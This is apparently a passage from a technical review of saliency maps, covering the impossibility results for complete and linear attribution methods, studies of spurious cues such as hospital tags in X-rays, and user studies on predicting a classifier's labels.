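People usually consult a saliency map to answer a practical question, such as whether a network relies on a watermark or what change to an image would alter the network's label. If the maps help, people who see them should answer such questions better than people who don't. Bilodeau and colleagues analyze mathematically what anyone, however skilled, could infer from an importance score. Other researchers have planted misleading cues in training images to test whether people can detect them using the maps, or have asked volunteers to predict a classifier's labels.

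### What an importance score can settle

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of a map as someone testing a hypothesis. The reader knows the score that a method gives to one feature, such as a pixel, and must choose between two claims about how the model's output changes when that feature moves by up to $\delta$. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. A decision rule $h$ converts the score into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

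$$\text{Spec}=\min_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \text{Sens}=\min_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f))$$

Here $\Phi(f)$ is the feature's score for model $f$, $\mathcal F_0$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, and $\mathcal F_1$ those for which the alternative is true. Specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one, both for the least favourable model. A reader who ignores the map and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$, which add to 1, so a useful map must raise the sum above 1.

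Their main theorem is that no rule can do this with a method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range under study, and that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent.

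An example with one feature shows why such methods fail. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and consider two models:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=1.5x-2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.8)$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in each case. But near $x=1$, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −1, so the score can't be used to predict whether raising the feature will raise the output. The proof works the same way, by altering a model far from the input so that any behaviour near the input can occur with any score.

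The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. In the example, the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that for small enough changes, the gradient can separate models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not, with perfect sensitivity and specificity. How small the changes must be depends on the model, as Srinivas and Fleuret's example of a fine wave shows. For larger changes, this separation is not guaranteed, because two models with the same gradient at an image can behave quite differently a short distance away.

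The theorem also covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. For models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they find baselines for which the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

### Eight datasets and a simpler alternative

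Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each, with different random seeds, and took 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time (a single pixel, for images) by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. This tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

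Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better than guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the gradient remained accurate over a larger range.

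The image result is worse for saliency maps than it may sound, because gradients describe the effects of small changes, and altering one pixel by a tenth of its range is a small change. Changes of 1 to 50 per cent gave similar results. Rounding may partly explain the image result, since even smaller changes often left the stored output the same. The result is also compatible with the success of gradient-sign attacks, because an advantage over guessing that is too slight to notice at one pixel can add up over thousands.

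Their alternative is to query the model instead of using scores. To find out whether some pixels affect the output, one gives them many random values and checks whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, any sizeable effect must span some minimum range of pixel values. Each query then has at least some fixed probability $q$ of revealing the effect, and the probability that $n$ queries all miss it is at most $(1-q)^n$. For a watermark covering ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with a sensitivity above 90 per cent and no false alarms, whether a 5 per cent change in the pixels can change the output by more than 1 per cent.

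That is feasible for ten pixels, but the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could examine a whole photograph this way. One also has to know which pixels to examine, and a saliency map would be valuable if it identified them.

### A background that gives away the label

Researchers can test whether maps expose a misleading cue by training a network to depend on one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it backgrounds with no animal, it labelled 97 per cent of them as the animal paired with that background in training, so it had learned the cue.

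They compared the maps with an ideal map that marks the background and leaves the animal dark. The plain gradient had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.62 to the ideal, while random static scored almost zero. The similarity rose to 0.83 when they weighted the ideal map by the network's own map for the bare background. This higher score is weaker evidence, because it compares two maps that the same method produced for the same background. The maps did mark the background, but that alone doesn't show that they would have looked different for a network that ignored it.

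In the accompanying user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, the network's labels and one kind of saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. SmoothGrad gave the same medians as plain gradients, and with Integrated Gradients both medians were 3.

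The difference for plain gradients is encouraging, and most participants who saw the background-dependent network said that the map had not highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the network. Every participant saw a map, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the networks from the labels alone. Participants seem to have judged the other faults mainly by the labels. They firmly rejected networks trained with wrong labels and networks whose last layer had been randomised, mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

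The maps would have been little help in detecting wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained one network with a tenth of the training labels flipped and another with the correct labels, then compared the two networks' maps of the mislabelled images. For every method, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

### Hospital tags in X-rays

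The 2020 experiment left open whether a map also highlights a cue that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (about 12,000 training images), grading arthritis from a knee X-ray (about 6,000), and recognising ten breeds of dog.

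In each task they trained some networks on images in which a cue identified one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital's tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network switched its prediction to the cue's class. They called a network reliant if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

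The table shows the SSIM for plain-gradient maps when the cue was a tag. The ideal map marks the tag and nothing else.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged image, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network, tagged image, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Reliant and normal networks, same tagged image | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
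| Reliant and normal networks, same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A doctor or engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a map could not safely conclude that the network was using it. The top row shows that the map of a network that relied on the tag resembled a map of the tag, but so did the map of a network that ignored it. On X-rays the difference was only 0.09, and on dogs the normal network's map was closer to the ideal. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some of these results might reflect Shah and colleagues' finding that the gradients of standard networks do not indicate the features those networks rely on.

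Guided backpropagation separated the two kinds of network better. It scored 0.81 for the reliant network and 0.61 for the normal one on hand X-rays, and 0.76 and 0.63 on knee X-rays. This is surprising because the method does so badly in the usual randomisation tests, and it is another sign that those tests do not predict which maps will be useful. Its scores for the normal networks are still high enough to cause false alarms.

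Some cues have no distinct shape that a map could highlight. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background of one class instead of adding a tag, no attribution method reliably showed that the network relied on the blur, even to someone who knew about it. They report that another group, which controlled precisely what its networks depended on, also found attribution methods ineffective for cues that people cannot readily see. Such cues occur in hospitals. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, and a scanner may well leave traces throughout an image.

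In these comparisons, a computer measured how similar the maps were. No doctors used the maps to make decisions, so the results show what information the maps contained but not what a radiologist would have concluded from it.

### When nobody suspects the cue

The tagged images in the table are relevant only when someone has already thought to look at a tag. A user who does not suspect the tag may see only untagged images, and would have to notice something wrong in the maps for those images.

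The bottom row of the table applies to this case. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the reliant and normal networks have similar maps for untagged images, a user gets no warning from them, and they conclude that none of the methods reliably revealed an unknown tag. For the plain gradient, the similarity was fairly low, at 0.32 to 0.42. But this difference is not much of a warning, because it may have nothing to do with the tag. Woerl and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way from different random starts also have quite different maps. A user also normally has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with.

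*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to measure this for every type of explanation. Even if explanations contain the information, people still have to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated networks that classify dog breeds, using the same five-point scale as before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and a control group saw only the predictions.

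With or without a warning, the median rating for a network that relied on a cue was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 in the control group. The maps made participants a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The only participants who rejected it had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as "hospital tag". Their median was 2. TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks to ask about, so it did not help participants who had no warning.

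The choice of images may make the maps look more useful than they are. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that studies which show people only images containing a fault assume a perfect selection of examples. In practice, an engineer may look through hundreds of maps without finding one that contains the cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners who suspect that a classifier relies on a tag to choose images containing the tag and compute the map for the class it favours. Practitioners can do this only if they already suspect the tag.

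### Predicting the classifier's labels

If a map explains a classifier's decisions, people who have studied several maps should be better at predicting its labels for new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. Some people saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting, because a map might reveal the label without helping people understand the classifier.

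There were three tasks with two classes each. One classifier told huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Another told two families of plants apart by their leaves, which is hard for people without training. The third was a standard 50-layer ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the classifier got half of the images shown wrong, so people could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

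The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had seen maps by that of people who had not, and combined the results over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped. Asterisks mark scores that differed significantly from the group without maps. The control map highlights conspicuous parts of the picture without using the classifier.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
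| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The plain gradient was one of the best methods for leaves and one of the worst for the biased classifier, where a warning matters most. For leaves, it mainly helped people learn faster. In the first round they predicted 83.2 per cent of the labels with maps and 70.1 per cent without, but by the third round the difference had narrowed to 82.4 against 78.6 per cent. For the huskies and wolves, people with maps did slightly worse in the first round but better in the third, with 73.3 against 62.9 per cent. More practice might therefore have made the plain gradient look better on that task.

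No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to a basic limitation of saliency maps, which show where the important regions are but not which of their features matter. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, it does not show whether the classifier uses their length, shape or colour. As evidence, they report that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This correlation covers only three tasks, but it fits the results for background blur, where knowing the location did not help either.

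They also compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test of faithfulness. Methods that scored better were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. A faithful map may be too complicated to learn from, or the test itself may be a poor measure, given the problems that retraining and blurring have revealed in such tests. Either way, a good deletion score is not evidence that people will understand the classifier.

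On two of the three tasks, people who saw the control maps predicted the labels less well than people who saw no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Ratings of trust therefore cannot replace tests of prediction. The 65 participants in the 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues found the maps more sufficient and trustworthy when the network had both adversarial training and smoothing. But they never had to predict what a network would do, so it is unknown whether they understood the network any better.

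### Turning a map into an experiment

Defenders of saliency maps can accept nearly all of this and still recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses. If a map highlights a hospital tag, a researcher can add the tag to other images, or remove it, and see whether the classifier's labels change. The evidence about the classifier then comes from the experiment, and the map is useful as long as it leads people to the right test more often than they would think of it themselves.

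Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study comes close to a complete example. The gradient maps highlighted the background, and the test with empty backgrounds confirmed that the background alone could determine the label. However, the researchers had planted this cue, so the maps did not lead to a discovery. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' lipstick experiment had no planted cue. The gradients unexpectedly suggested that the classifier used the eyes, and replacing the eyes confirmed it. But those gradients were averaged over many images, which makes them less noisy than a single map.

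An experiment can also correct a wrong conclusion drawn from a map. In the X-ray study, the tag stood out in the maps of normal networks too, and a reader might well have concluded that those networks relied on it. Adding the tag to other images would have corrected this mistake, since it switched fewer than 10 per cent of their labels to the tag's class, compared with more than 85 per cent for the networks that did rely on it. This test takes a few hundred queries at most, and its result is much easier to interpret than the difference between an SSIM of 0.65 and one of 0.56.

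Once an experiment has confirmed that the network relies on a harmful cue, people can correct the network by removing the cue from the training images or by penalising gradients at the cue's location. Ross and colleagues used the gradient penalty on grey squares that revealed the digit. Both remedies require knowing what the cue is and where it appears.

The edited image has to be realistic. A hospital might encounter an image with an added tag but not one with a piece of bone cut out, and the label may change in the second case only because the image looks strange. In the planted-trigger benchmark, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the highlighted pixels with those from a clean original, which someone investigating a real attack would rarely have.

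Testing only what the maps highlight cannot show that a network is free of misleading cues. A map may be dark at a cue whose effect is saturated, and it cannot outline a cue that is spread over the whole picture. Researchers therefore also need to test changes they suspect for other reasons, such as a different scanner or hospital.
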